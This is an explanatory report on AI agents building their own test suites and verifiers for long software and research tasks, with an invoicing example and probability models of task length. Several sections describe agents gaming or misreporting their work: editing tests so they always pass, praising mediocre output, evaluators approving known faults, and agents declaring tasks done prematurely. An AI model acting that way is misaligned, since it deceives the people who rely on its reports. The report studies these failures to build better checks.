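# AI agents that write their own tests and verifiers for long, open-ended tasks

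## Agents, long tasks and the need for a verifier

An AI agent is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) that uses tools to work on a task in repeated steps. At each step, the model writes an instruction, such as a command to run code or change a file. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next instruction. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

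By 2026 some agents ran this way for days, with nobody reading each step. Such an agent needs a way to check whether its work is right, and most real tasks don't come with one. Whether agents can create that check themselves, by writing their own tests, affects how long a task they can finish and how much paid work they could take over.

### Working from notes

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions and keeps the loop going. The harness matters a good deal on long tasks because a model has no running memory of its work. At each step, the model can use only the text that the harness puts in its context window, which includes the instructions, earlier messages and the results of past commands. The window has a fixed limit, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and several days of commands, error messages and file listings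 far exceed it.

A larger context window helps less than one might expect. Anthropic's guide describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the window's contents less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The guide attributes this partly to the models' architecture, which relates every token to every other and so creates *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, and partly to training data in which short sequences are more common than long ones.

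So an agent has to work from notes and files on a task that lasts days. As the context window fills, the model can summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. The agent can also keep a to-do list or a log of decisions in a file and read it back later. It can start subagents, which each do one part of the task in a clean window and return a summary. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return one or two thousand. A more drastic option, which Anthropic used in a harness for building whole applications, is to clear the window and start a fresh agent from a handoff file.

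All of these discard information, and it is hard to know at the time which details will matter later. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says It Solved The Long-running AI Agent Problem* describes two failures that Anthropic's engineers saw. In one, an agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context window partway through, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. In the other, an agent started when some features already worked and concluded from that progress that the whole job was done.

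Particular failures of this sort can disappear with the next model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) says that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. Anthropic's engineers cleared the context window because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the window filled. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not, so they removed the step.

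The dependence on notes is less likely to go away, and it is one reason checking matters more on long tasks than on short ones. A log entry such as "discounts finished" records what an earlier session concluded but gives no evidence that the conclusion was right. The next session can get that evidence by rerunning a test that the earlier session left behind.

### Verifiers and how they fail

Suppose a firm asks an agent to replace the program that has produced its invoices for fifteen years. The agent gets the old program (which still runs), the database of customers and past invoices, and a four-page description that covers perhaps half of what the program does. Nobody has written any tests. The description gives the tax rates but not how the program rounds the tax on an order of many small items, or what happens when a customer returns half of a discounted order. The firm also wants invoices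 in a second currency, which the old program never produced.

The agent lacks a verifier here, meaning a program, or a model given instructions, that accepts or rejects a finished piece of work. For software, the verifier is usually a test suite, a collection of automatic tests that each run the software on some input and compare the result with the expected one. A test of the invoicing program might enter an order for three items and compare the total with one that a bookkeeper calculated by hand. Hidden tests are used to grade the work, and the agent can't see them, so it can't write a program that just returns the expected answers to those inputs. If a trusted program already does the job, it can serve as a reference program, and its outputs can be used in place of the hand-calculated answers.

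A verifier is in one respect harder to write than the work it checks. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, point out that an agent solving a task needs only one valid solution, while a verifier must accept all the valid solutions and reject the invalid ones. A false acceptance means passing work that is wrong. For example, a test that looks only at the total will pass an invoice with the wrong tax line. A false rejection means failing work that is right, as when a test compares the printed page with the old one character by character and fails a correct invoice because the date reads "5 March" instead of "05/03". The agent builds on the mistake after a false acceptance, whereas a false rejection makes it spend time repairing something that worked, which it may well break.

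Both errors reflect a problem that more careful coding cannot remove. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argue that every verifier is only a proxy for what a person wants, and that people often cannot fully state what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. The bookkeeper in the example may remember the rule about returned goods only after seeing a credit note that breaks it.

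The gap between proxy and intention also makes reward hacking possible, where an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure's designers intended. For example, an agent could edit the invoicing tests so that they always pass.

Asking an agent whether its work is good is no substitute for a verifier. Anthropic's engineers found that when asked to judge their own work, agents praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. In one trial, an agent working alone built a tool for making video games. The screens looked mostly right, but the characters in the game did not respond to any input, and nothing visible showed where the fault was. This is a silent miss, a mistake in work that the agent has reported as done and that nothing has flagged.

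### Where the verifier comes from

For some tasks, the verifier exists before the agent starts. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without access to its source code and must reproduce its output exactly. The work can take a very long time, but the original program always supplies the correct output.

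For other tasks a person writes the verifier. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, call this slow and expensive, and say it can go badly even with experts. Their example is SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and 68.3% of the tasks were discarded. Of the remaining tasks, 500 became a benchmark. A year later, 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

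When no verifier is supplied, the agent must write one itself, using the same task description and files it has for doing the work. Zhang and colleagues identify two difficulties with this. A coding agent normally finds its errors by running tests, but it can't test a verifier this way because the work the verifier will judge doesn't exist yet. The verifier must also check requirements that the task description leaves out. For example, company policy requires an agent handling a refund to get the customer's confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards, but the refund request mentions neither.

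Real projects can mix all of these. In the invoicing example, the agent can run randomly chosen orders through the old and new programs and compare the results, as Osmani (2026) recommends in *Agentic Verification* when replacing a system. That would cover most ordinary invoices, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the old program, and it can't check the second currency. The bookkeeper might write out twenty correct invoices by hand. The agent would have to check for itself whatever those twenty invoices and the old program's correct results don't cover.

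Most paid work has even less to start from than this. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most jobs involve dealing with other people and do not consist of well-specified tasks whose success an algorithm can score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that workplace tasks connect to other tasks, that goals shift along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that agents increasingly produce reports and spreadsheets, which take substantial work to assess. A market analysis, for example, has no reference program to compare it with. These are the judgments of people who build and study AI evaluations. None of them rests on a count of jobs, but they agree with one another, and it is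 hard to think of a profession that contradicts them.

Benchmarks tend to hide the difficulty of verification. They usually need a score that a machine can compute, and a benchmark scored this way can only contain tasks that somebody has already worked out how to verify. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin, a critic of METR's measurements, quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments.

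### How to measure the length of a task

The usual measure is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR. They paid professionals to attempt software tasks, timed the successful attempts, ran each agent several times on every task and then fitted a curve for the probability *p* that the agent succeeds:

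$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted for each agent. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero, so an agent has a 50% chance of success when *t* = *h*, which makes *h* its 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For 2025 models, the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

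The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, which can differ greatly from how long the agent runs. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit for MirrorCode in 14 hours, while the benchmark's makers estimate that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. By METR's measure, that is a task of weeks. Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days, but that alone doesn't show how long a person would have needed.

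Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier work. The human times also come from people who are new to the project. On a small set of tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

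METR scores all of these tasks automatically. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, and they noticed in failed runs that agents struggled without clear feedback. A horizon of weeks on a task like MirrorCode therefore does not imply the same horizon on the invoicing program.

### The claim under examination

If missing feedback limits agents, an agent that could create its own feedback might overcome that limit. Ryan Greenblatt makes a version of this argument in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research (SWE means software engineering). The agent writes a test suite, then works against it for as long as necessary. It can usually recover from a bad decision because the tests expose the mistake and it tries again. Beyond some point, Greenblatt writes, "sufficient generality and error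 recovery allows for infinite time horizon".

Greenblatt applies this to software that is easy to verify, takes few resources to verify, and needs few new ideas. This report examines a broader claim, that an agent able to write a good enough verifier for any task it has can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, and so finish tasks of any length. On this view, an agent can make a task easy to verify even if it wasn't at first. A METR researcher writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence reaches a similar conclusion by splitting large projects into pieces short enough for agents to handle, but doubts that this will fully work.

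The software trainer Jason Gorman holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) considers reliable unattended runs of hours or days highly improbable, and suspects that many people who report them have broken code and do not know it. Gorman bases this partly on mutation testing, which means planting small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, but does not say how many projects inform this judgment of the reports. Gorman does identify a weakness in them. An agent can repair only the faults its verifier catches, so a run with many undetected faults looks much like a successful one from outside.

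Much therefore depends on what counts as "good enough", which raises three questions. The first is how often the verifiers that agents write pass wrong work or fail correct work. The second is what else limits work that lasts for days, even when the verifier is sound. Greenblatt, for example, reports poor judgment, bad choices about what to do next and a tendency to stop early. The third is how much human labour agents could replace if they can write adequate verifiers, since somebody at the firm still has to know what a correct invoice is.

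## How an agent writes, tests and uses its own verifier

An agent without a verifier can make one by working in a loop. It splits the request into separate requirements, finds something that can determine the correct result for each, and writes tests from that. It then tests the tests, runs them on the work, fixes what fails and runs them again. It adds a test whenever it finds a new kind of fault, and continues until it meets a stopping condition. Careful programmers worked roughly like this long before language models. In 2025 and 2026, the makers of agents built parts of the loop into their products so that it can run for hours without human involvement.

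Running a thousand tests costs little. Knowing the correct result of each one is much harder, as the invoicing program shows.

### From a request to a list of requirements

An agent can't directly test a request like "replace the invoicing program", so it has to break the request into statements that a test could show to be false, such as "a customer who returns half of a discounted order gets back half of the discounted price".

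*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's harnesses, from November 2025, in which a separate agent writes a file of features, each with a description, steps for checking it and a field that marks it as not yet passing. In every later session, an agent picks one failing feature, builds it, tests it in a browser and changes the field only if the check succeeds. The file for a copy of the claude.ai website held over 200 features, according to ZenML, which keeps a database of such systems. Because unfinished features stay marked as failing, an agent that starts partway through is less likely to mistake a half-built website for a finished one.

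Leaving a step out of an entry can let a faulty program pass. In a sample entry for a chat program, the agent sends a message, checks that it appears in the channel, then reloads the page and checks again. Without the reload, a program that displayed the message but never stored it would pass.

Wilson says that long lists written at the start could also commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions. In a later harness, a planning agent described the product only in broad terms. Before each stretch of work, the coding agent proposed what it would build and how to check it, and a separate evaluator agent reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. Anthropic's engineers report that the agreement for their game maker's level editor had 27 criteria.

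A list of requirements leaves out whatever nobody thought of. The security company Trail of Bits, which uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find bugs, has a partial remedy. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers ask Codex to draft its own goal, look for ways a run could meet that goal without doing the work properly, and close those loopholes before the run starts. Codex also skipped parts of a codebase even when the engineers told it to read everything, so they wrote a tool that records which lines it has read. An agent on the invoicing job could similarly ask how a program might meet every requirement on the list and still send out a wrong invoice. For example, the program might round amounts incorrectly, and the four-page description of the job doesn't mention rounding.

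### Where the correct answers come from

Each test needs a source of truth for the expected result, and the obvious one is a written specification. The agent reads "standard rate 5%" and writes a test that expects 50 cents of tax on a 10-dollar item. Such a test can catch mistakes in the old program because it doesn't depend on that program. But the same model usually reads the specification twice, once to write the code and once to write the tests. If it misreads a sentence the same way both times, the incorrect code will pass the test.

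A specification also can't settle what it leaves out. Take an order with two lines of 50 cents each, taxed at 5%, and suppose that half cents round up. The tax on each line is 2.5 cents. A program that rounds each line gets 3 cents twice, or 6 cents. A program that adds the lines first gets 5% of one dollar, which is exactly 5 cents. With *x*ᵢ for the price of line *i* in cents, the two rules are:

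$$\text{each line: } \sum_i \operatorname{round}(0.05\,x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{the sum: } \operatorname{round}\Big(0.05\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

The firm's description fits both formulas. Tests on single-line orders can't distinguish them, because both give the same result when there is only one line. An agent could write five hundred such tests, pass them all and still get the tax wrong on thousands of real invoices. It can find out which rule the firm uses only by running the old program. The agent enters the two-line order, and the program prints 6 cents.

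That is the simplest case of **comparison with a reference program**, which the agent can repeat on as many inputs as it can generate. In *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) used this method to translate Zopfli, Google's 3,000-line compression library, from C into Rust. The system recorded what each function did as the original ran and turned the recordings into tests for the matching function in the translation. Jain then validated the finished translation against the original on a million inputs.

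Even a large number of test inputs can miss an error if they are the wrong kind. At a 5% tax rate, with prices drawn at random to the cent, the two rounding rules disagree on a quarter of two-line orders, and twenty random orders would miss the difference only about 0.3% of the time. But if the agent takes its prices from the firm's real catalogue, where every price ends in 99 cents, the tax on each item ends in 0.95 of a cent. The rules then agree on every order of up to ten lines with one item each, so even a million such orders would show no difference. They first disagree at eleven lines.

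Some tests don't need an expected answer for each input. In **property testing**, the agent states a rule that must hold for every input, and software generates inputs that might break it. For example, the total must equal the items plus the tax, and a refund must never exceed what the customer paid. This method is good at finding crashes and strange cases that nobody would have written down. It is weaker at choosing between two sensible answers. For example, a rule that the tax must be within half a cent per line of the exact figure allows both 5 and 6 cents on the two-line order.

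**Relations between outputs** work in a similar way, except that the agent runs the program twice on related inputs and compares the results (programmers call this metamorphic testing). For example, reversing the order of the items shouldn't change the total. The method helps most where nobody knows the right output for any single input, as with a simulation. Its weakness is that a relation can sound obvious but be false. An agent might assume that splitting one line of two items into two lines of one item shouldn't change the tax. Under the old program's rule, that split raises the tax on two 50-cent items from 5 cents to 6, so this test would reject a correct program.

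A **formal proof checker** gives the strongest guarantee of these methods. The agent writes a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do and a proof that the program does it. A checker such as Lean then verifies each step of the proof. A valid proof covers every possible input and relies only on the checker's basic rules and whatever the statement assumes. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on a checker of this kind. The checker can't check whether the statement is the one somebody wanted. An agent could prove that its program correctly rounds the tax on the sum for every possible order, and the firm would still get 5 cents where it expects 6. Mathematicians often agreed on the statement of a famous problem long ago, but for the invoices, finding the right statement is most of the difficulty.

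### Using the finished product, and grading it

All of those methods test code by running it directly, and a program can pass such tests and still not work for its user. Anthropic's evaluator agent therefore opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. Prabaker and Wilson report a fault in the order in which a web server matched addresses to functions. Tests of the individual pieces did not detect it, but it could break the running application.

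Cognition built the same idea into Devin, its software engineering agent, which has its own computer in the cloud and can take screenshots, click and type. *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* (Pesok, 2026) reports that Devin at first tested unrelated parts of the product, got lost during setup, or missed the behaviour it had just changed. Cognition now has Devin write a test plan from the source code first, because without the code the models assumed routes through the application that didn't exist. Devin also records what it expects to see immediately before each action. Pesok says this makes it misreport results less often, because an expectation already on record is harder to explain away. The post gives no figures for either change, so its claims are best read as an engineer's experience with a product that the company sells.

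Testing a program through its screen can miss errors. A screenshot taken too early or too late misses a message that appears briefly, and Devin may get confused about whether it appeared. Models also sometimes run a script in the browser to force the program into the right state instead of clicking through to it, so the test skips the buttons a customer would use. An agent also can't judge what it can't perceive. When one of Anthropic's harnesses built a program for making music, the evaluator could set the tempo and lay down a drum track, but it couldn't hear the result, which people found poor. On the invoicing job, a browser test would catch a tax line that runs off the edge of the page but would miss 5 cents in place of 6, because the wrong amount looks normal.

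When the work is something like a report, with no program to run, **a model can grade it against written criteria**. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) demonstrates this with an Anthropic product of the same name. One agent writes a short brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. A second agent, the grader, gets the brief and a rubric (a list of criteria), but not the writer's reasoning. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders usually fail by approving everything. For example, if the rubric only requires the brief to cover electricity demand charges, the grader can pass a paragraph on the subject without opening a source. The grader has to find a specific figure if the rubric requires one, either in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating cost.

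In their run, the grader rejected the first draft because it gave no such figure and took a charging company's net loss from a news article. The second draft cited a document on the US securities regulator's website, which the grader identified as a press release the company had filed there. The grader accepted the third draft, and the whole run took just under 13 minutes. But the rubric required the loss from the company's *most recent* annual or quarterly report, and the accepted draft gave the figure for 2024. The run's log dates from May 2026, by which time a listed American company would normally have filed its 2025 accounts. The grader's verdict doesn't mention the date, so it seems to have enforced the criterion about the type of document but overlooked the one about its age.

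Combining these methods can help because they miss different things. Jain compared two verifiers on the 500 real software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using each to choose the best of 26 attempted repairs per task. The verifier that ran tests written by a model chose a correct repair for 43.7% of tasks, and the one that only read the record of each attempt did so for 42.8%. Using both raised this to 51.0%.

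### Testing the tests

As Zhang and colleagues noted in *Veritas*, an agent can't try out a verifier on work that doesn't exist yet. But it can test the verifier on small pieces of work, made or found, that are known to be right or wrong. Trail of Bits does this with past security holes. Codex turns each one into a search rule for similar code, and the rule must flag the version with the hole but not the repaired version. These conditions guard against rules that find nothing or flag everything. The rules later flagged 11 similar pieces of code across several projects.

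Most software has no well-documented history of faults, so programmers plant some. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. If at least one test fails on a copy, the suite has caught the planted fault; otherwise the fault has survived, and the suite has a gap.

Suppose the agent's new invoicing program rounds the tax on each line, as the old program does, and its forty tests each use an order with a single line. To check the tests, a tool makes two altered copies of the program. In one, it changes the tax rate from 5% to 6%, and a test fails. In the other, it rounds the total tax instead of the tax on each line, and all forty tests pass because the two rules give the same result for a single line. The agent therefore adds a test with two 50-cent lines and an expected tax of 6 cents. The second copy fails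 this test because it computes 5 cents.

The usual score is the share of planted faults that the suite catches, excluding changes that don't affect what the program does. No tool can identify all of those changes automatically. For example, if the program sorts the lines before adding them up, removing the sort may leave every total the same, and somebody has to work out that no test could catch the change. Running the whole suite once for each planted fault is also slow on a large program.

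A more serious limit is that a suite can get a high score even when its expected results are wrong. Suppose the agent never consulted the old program, guessed that tax is rounded on the sum, and wrote both the program and the two-line test to match, with an expected tax of 5 cents. The planted fault now makes the program round each line, which is the rule the firm really uses, and the suite catches it. The agent gets a perfect score even though its invoices are wrong, because mutation testing measures whether a suite reacts to changes in the program, not whether the program was right in the first place. It is still a good test for thin suites of the kind that worry Gorman.

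### Tasks and verifiers as training data

Researchers have measured the effect of testing verifiers most directly in a related use, training agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. This requires many tasks that a program can score. Writing them by hand is slow, so agents now write them too.

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, explored settings such as a simulated shop and invented tasks in them. For each task, the model wrote an instruction, a verifier, an example solution and three examples of failure. Removing tasks whose verifier didn't run left 47.7% of the tasks. Also requiring the example solution to pass left 9.5%, and requiring the failure examples to fail as well left 5.2%.

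One of the researchers then labelled 50 attempts under each rule by hand. Requiring a solution that passed removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist, but false acceptances went up. A verifier that accepts everything always survives this filter, because it accepts the example solution. By the figures above, only about one working verifier in five survived, which would make the accept-everything kind roughly five times as common as before. Some of the remaining verifiers passed an agent that had done nothing. Requiring verifiers to reject the example failures left no false acceptances in the sample, although 50 attempts are too few to rule out a rate of a few per cent. Many tasks were still unfair to the agent because the instruction left out necessary information, as in "Help me return one of my latest orders", which doesn't identify the order.

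Training on 800 of these tasks raised the model's average success rate on existing tests from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model judged attempts by reading them, reached 12.9%. That method also invented tasks without exploring the setting first, so the difference can't all be attributed to the verifiers. The model was small even for 2025, and a stronger one would presumably lose fewer tasks to the filters. But the problem with checking only the right answer doesn't depend on the model's size.

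Later systems guard against faulty verifiers in different ways. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) uses a generated task for training only if the task's own solution passes its own tests, but a verifier that accepts everything would also meet this condition. *CrossEnv* (2026) also requires at least two attempts by agents to succeed. This is better evidence that the task is possible, but it still doesn't show much about whether the verifier rejects wrong work. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) goes further by having a model, and then a more expensive agent, judge several different agents' attempts at each task. The two judges' verdicts help identify verifiers that need revising.

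How strict a checker should be also depends on whether it is used in training or in ordinary work. OpenAI's researchers write that a checker used in training can be over-sensitive, but a tool that reviews programmers' code can't, because programmers would stop trusting it. Even when no programmer sees the false alarms, as when an agent checks its own work overnight, they can lead the agent to break correct code.

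### Running, repairing and adding tests

In Anthropic's November 2025 harness, before changing anything in a session, the agent reads the log, starts the program and runs a quick test to confirm that the program still works. Otherwise, it could build a new feature on something it had broken in the previous session.

When a test fails, either the program or the test may be wrong, and the agent has to find out which. Suppose a randomly generated order with fourteen lines totals one cent less in the new invoicing program than in the old one. The agent removes lines one at a time, as long as the difference remains, until only two lines of 50 cents each are left. With so small an order, it is easy to see that the cause is the rounding. The agent fixes the rounding, reruns the whole suite to check that nothing else broke, and keeps the two-line order as a permanent test to catch the fault if a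 later session reintroduces it.

The agent may also have made similar mistakes elsewhere. If it misjudged rounding on tax, it may have done the same on discounts and credit notes, so an agent that adds a test only for the exact case it has just repaired will probably miss others. When engineers at Trail of Bits gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked it to find similar ones, it found nothing. When they cut the description to one sentence about the general kind of bug, Codex found many. The engineers reported nine, three of which had been fixed by the time they wrote about the work.

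The evaluator also needs repairs. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude was at first a poor evaluator. It would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant, and approve the result. It also tested the obvious paths but not the unusual ones. Over several rounds, an engineer read its logs for verdicts that a person would have disputed and rewrote its instructions. It still missed faults in features deep in the application. No one checked the applications during the run, but they depended on a good deal of human judgment that had gone into the evaluator beforehand.

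Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, explains that an agent is an unreliable judge of its own work because its context window fills up with its own assumptions and reasoning. A second agent with a fresh context sees only the work and the criteria. It still tends to be generous towards text and code from a language model, but Anthropic's engineers found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

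The game maker cost over 20 times as much to build with the full harness as with one agent working alone, though the lone agent's version didn't work. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineers dropped the check after each stretch of work and ran the evaluator only when the coding agent thought it had finished. Built this way, the music program took about four hours and cost $124, and the evaluator still found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. The engineers concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for only when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone, a limit that changes with each model.

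### Deciding when to stop

Agents tend to stop too early. The first popular remedy was a crude loop that kept giving the agent the same goal. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley used this method in mid-2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) recounts that both Codex and Claude Code had made it a built-in feature by the spring of 2026. The user types a goal once, and the agent keeps working until it has met the goal, though the two products differ in what determines whether it has.

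In Codex, the model doing the work also decides whether the goal is complete. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, observes that the feature seems to consist mainly of instructions that Codex inserts at the end of each turn. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that these instructions require the model to compare the goal with evidence, such as test results and changed files, before marking it complete. This is more demanding than asking the model whether it is finished, but the model is still judging its own work. The run can also end because it has used up its budget or hit an obstacle that needs a person, and neither counts as success.

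According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses a second, small and fast model to read the goal and the conversation after each turn and judge whether the goal is met, not yet met, or impossible. This model doesn't run commands or open files, so it has access only to what the working agent has brought into the conversation. It can catch an agent that stops with tests still failing or announces success without running any. But if the agent ran forty single-line invoice tests and all passed, the second model can't detect that they were the wrong tests. A user who wants a firmer check can set up a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent tries to stop.

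The grader in Outcomes is one of the more thorough ones, since it has the same tools as the writer and inspects the finished work itself. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, it allows three rounds by default and up to twenty if the user asks, and a run that reaches the limit ends without a pass. Martin describes the Claude Code command and Outcomes as versions of one idea. Both give the judge a separate context, but the Outcomes grader is a much better check because it can open the file, while the command's judge only reads a conversation about it.

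Whoever decides when the task is finished needs a condition that can be met and recognised. One of the worst goals Trail of Bits saw was "find bugs in [project]". The goal had no clear end point, so Codex kept reporting trivial bugs and using up tokens. On heavily audited code, Codex sometimes stopped without finding any bugs, so the engineers now write into the goal that this doesn't count as finished.

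For the invoicing program, a reasonable condition might be that every requirement has a passing test, that the suite catches every planted fault that matters, and that 100,000 random orders in a row show no difference from the old program. The last part has a definite meaning. If a fraction *p* of orders would come out differently, the chance that *n* independent random orders all agree is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the largest *p* that the result leaves plausible:

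$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100,000 orders, that is about three in 100,000. The figure holds only for orders like the ones the agent generated, so a test on three-line orders gives no assurance to a firm whose orders have a hundred lines.

That leaves the invoices in the second currency, for which the agent has neither a description nor old outputs. OpenAI's guide describes a similar case, in which Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper published without the random seeds and trained models behind its results. Its goal included instructions to separate what it had reproduced from what it had only approximated and what it couldn't settle, and it stopped with a partial reproduction labelled as one. An agent on the invoicing job could do the same. It can add support for the second currency and show the bookkeeper a sample invoice, but any test it wrote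 for the rounding would only check its own guess.

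## Theory of how checking extends the length of a task

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Simple probability shows how far checking can make up for that, and what it would take to remove the limit on task length. Most of the formulas below use round numbers for illustration. They show which conditions matter on long tasks, but they can't predict how well a real agent would do.

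### Catching mistakes at once

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability *q*, independently of the other steps, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the whole task. The agent checks each step as soon as it finishes it, and catches and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes on the spot. A step then does lasting damage with probability *q*(1 − *c*), so the chance of getting through *n* steps is

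$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - q(1-c)\big)^n$$

With mistakes in 1% of steps and no checking, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, it completes the task 90% of the time. Its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps without checking and after 693 steps with it. When the mistake rate *q* is small, immediate checking that catches a fraction *c* of mistakes multiplies the length an agent can reach by about 1/(1 − *c*), for any target success rate. Catching 99% of mistakes therefore makes the reachable task about a hundred times longer. The chance of success still falls as tasks get longer, and at 10,000 steps the agent that catches nine mistakes in ten has about one chance in 22,000 of succeeding.

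Making fewer mistakes also lengthens the task an agent can finish, since halving *q* doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. The formula assumes that steps are independent, but the paper found that real models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own errors. Larger models had this problem too, although reasoning before answering reduced it. An agent that builds on its own unchecked work, the subject of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), may therefore do worse than the formula predicts, and early checking may lengthen the task by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *c*).

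### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's measurements in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Instead of counting steps, Ord supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

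The formula fit METR's data fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, where the formula gives a third. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents of the time were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people METR had timed seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen below 1% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may repair more of their mistakes. Ord also suggested that the human curve averages people of different ability, and such an average flattens out even if nobody recovers from mistakes.

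In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

λ stretches the whole curve, and *k* sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the half-life model. When *k* is lower, failures become less frequent the further the agent gets. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a larger λ but about the same *k*.

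With *k* at 0.6, agents look better on very long tasks than Ord had thought and worse on short ones. At four times its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 6%. But its 90% horizon is only about one twenty-third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and makes the 99% horizon twenty times as long, so Ord calls horizons at that level deeply uncertain. This uncertainty matters because a lot of paid work needs a success rate of about 99%.

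A failure rate can fall because agents recover from their mistakes, but it can also fall because it is averaged over tasks of different difficulty. Averaging over people of different ability has the same effect. A falling rate therefore doesn't show whether agents find their old mistakes.

### Finding old mistakes

For a task of unlimited length, the agent has to be able to find a mistake long after making it. The simplest model of this has two states. The work is either sound or broken. At each step, sound work breaks unnoticed with probability *a*, and the agent finds and repairs broken work with probability *b*. If the work starts out sound, the chance that it is sound after *n* steps is

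$$P_n = \frac{b}{a+b} + \frac{a}{a+b}\,(1-a-b)^n$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so success levels off at *b*/(*a* + *b*). Let *a* be 0.001, the rate of lasting damage for the agent that caught nine mistakes in ten. Let *b* be 0.01, so that a mistake stays hidden for 100 steps on average. Success levels off at 91%, whether the task runs for ten thousand steps or ten million. If the agent finishes with 300 steps of testing in which it builds nothing new, the chance that the work is broken drops from 9% to less than half a percent.

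This is the arithmetic behind the idea that an agent with a good enough verifier could finish a task of any length. It depends on the generous assumptions that repairs never break anything else and that *b* stays the same as the project grows, which requires the agent to keep rerunning its old tests along with the new ones. The most important assumption is that the agent has some chance of finding every kind of mistake it makes.

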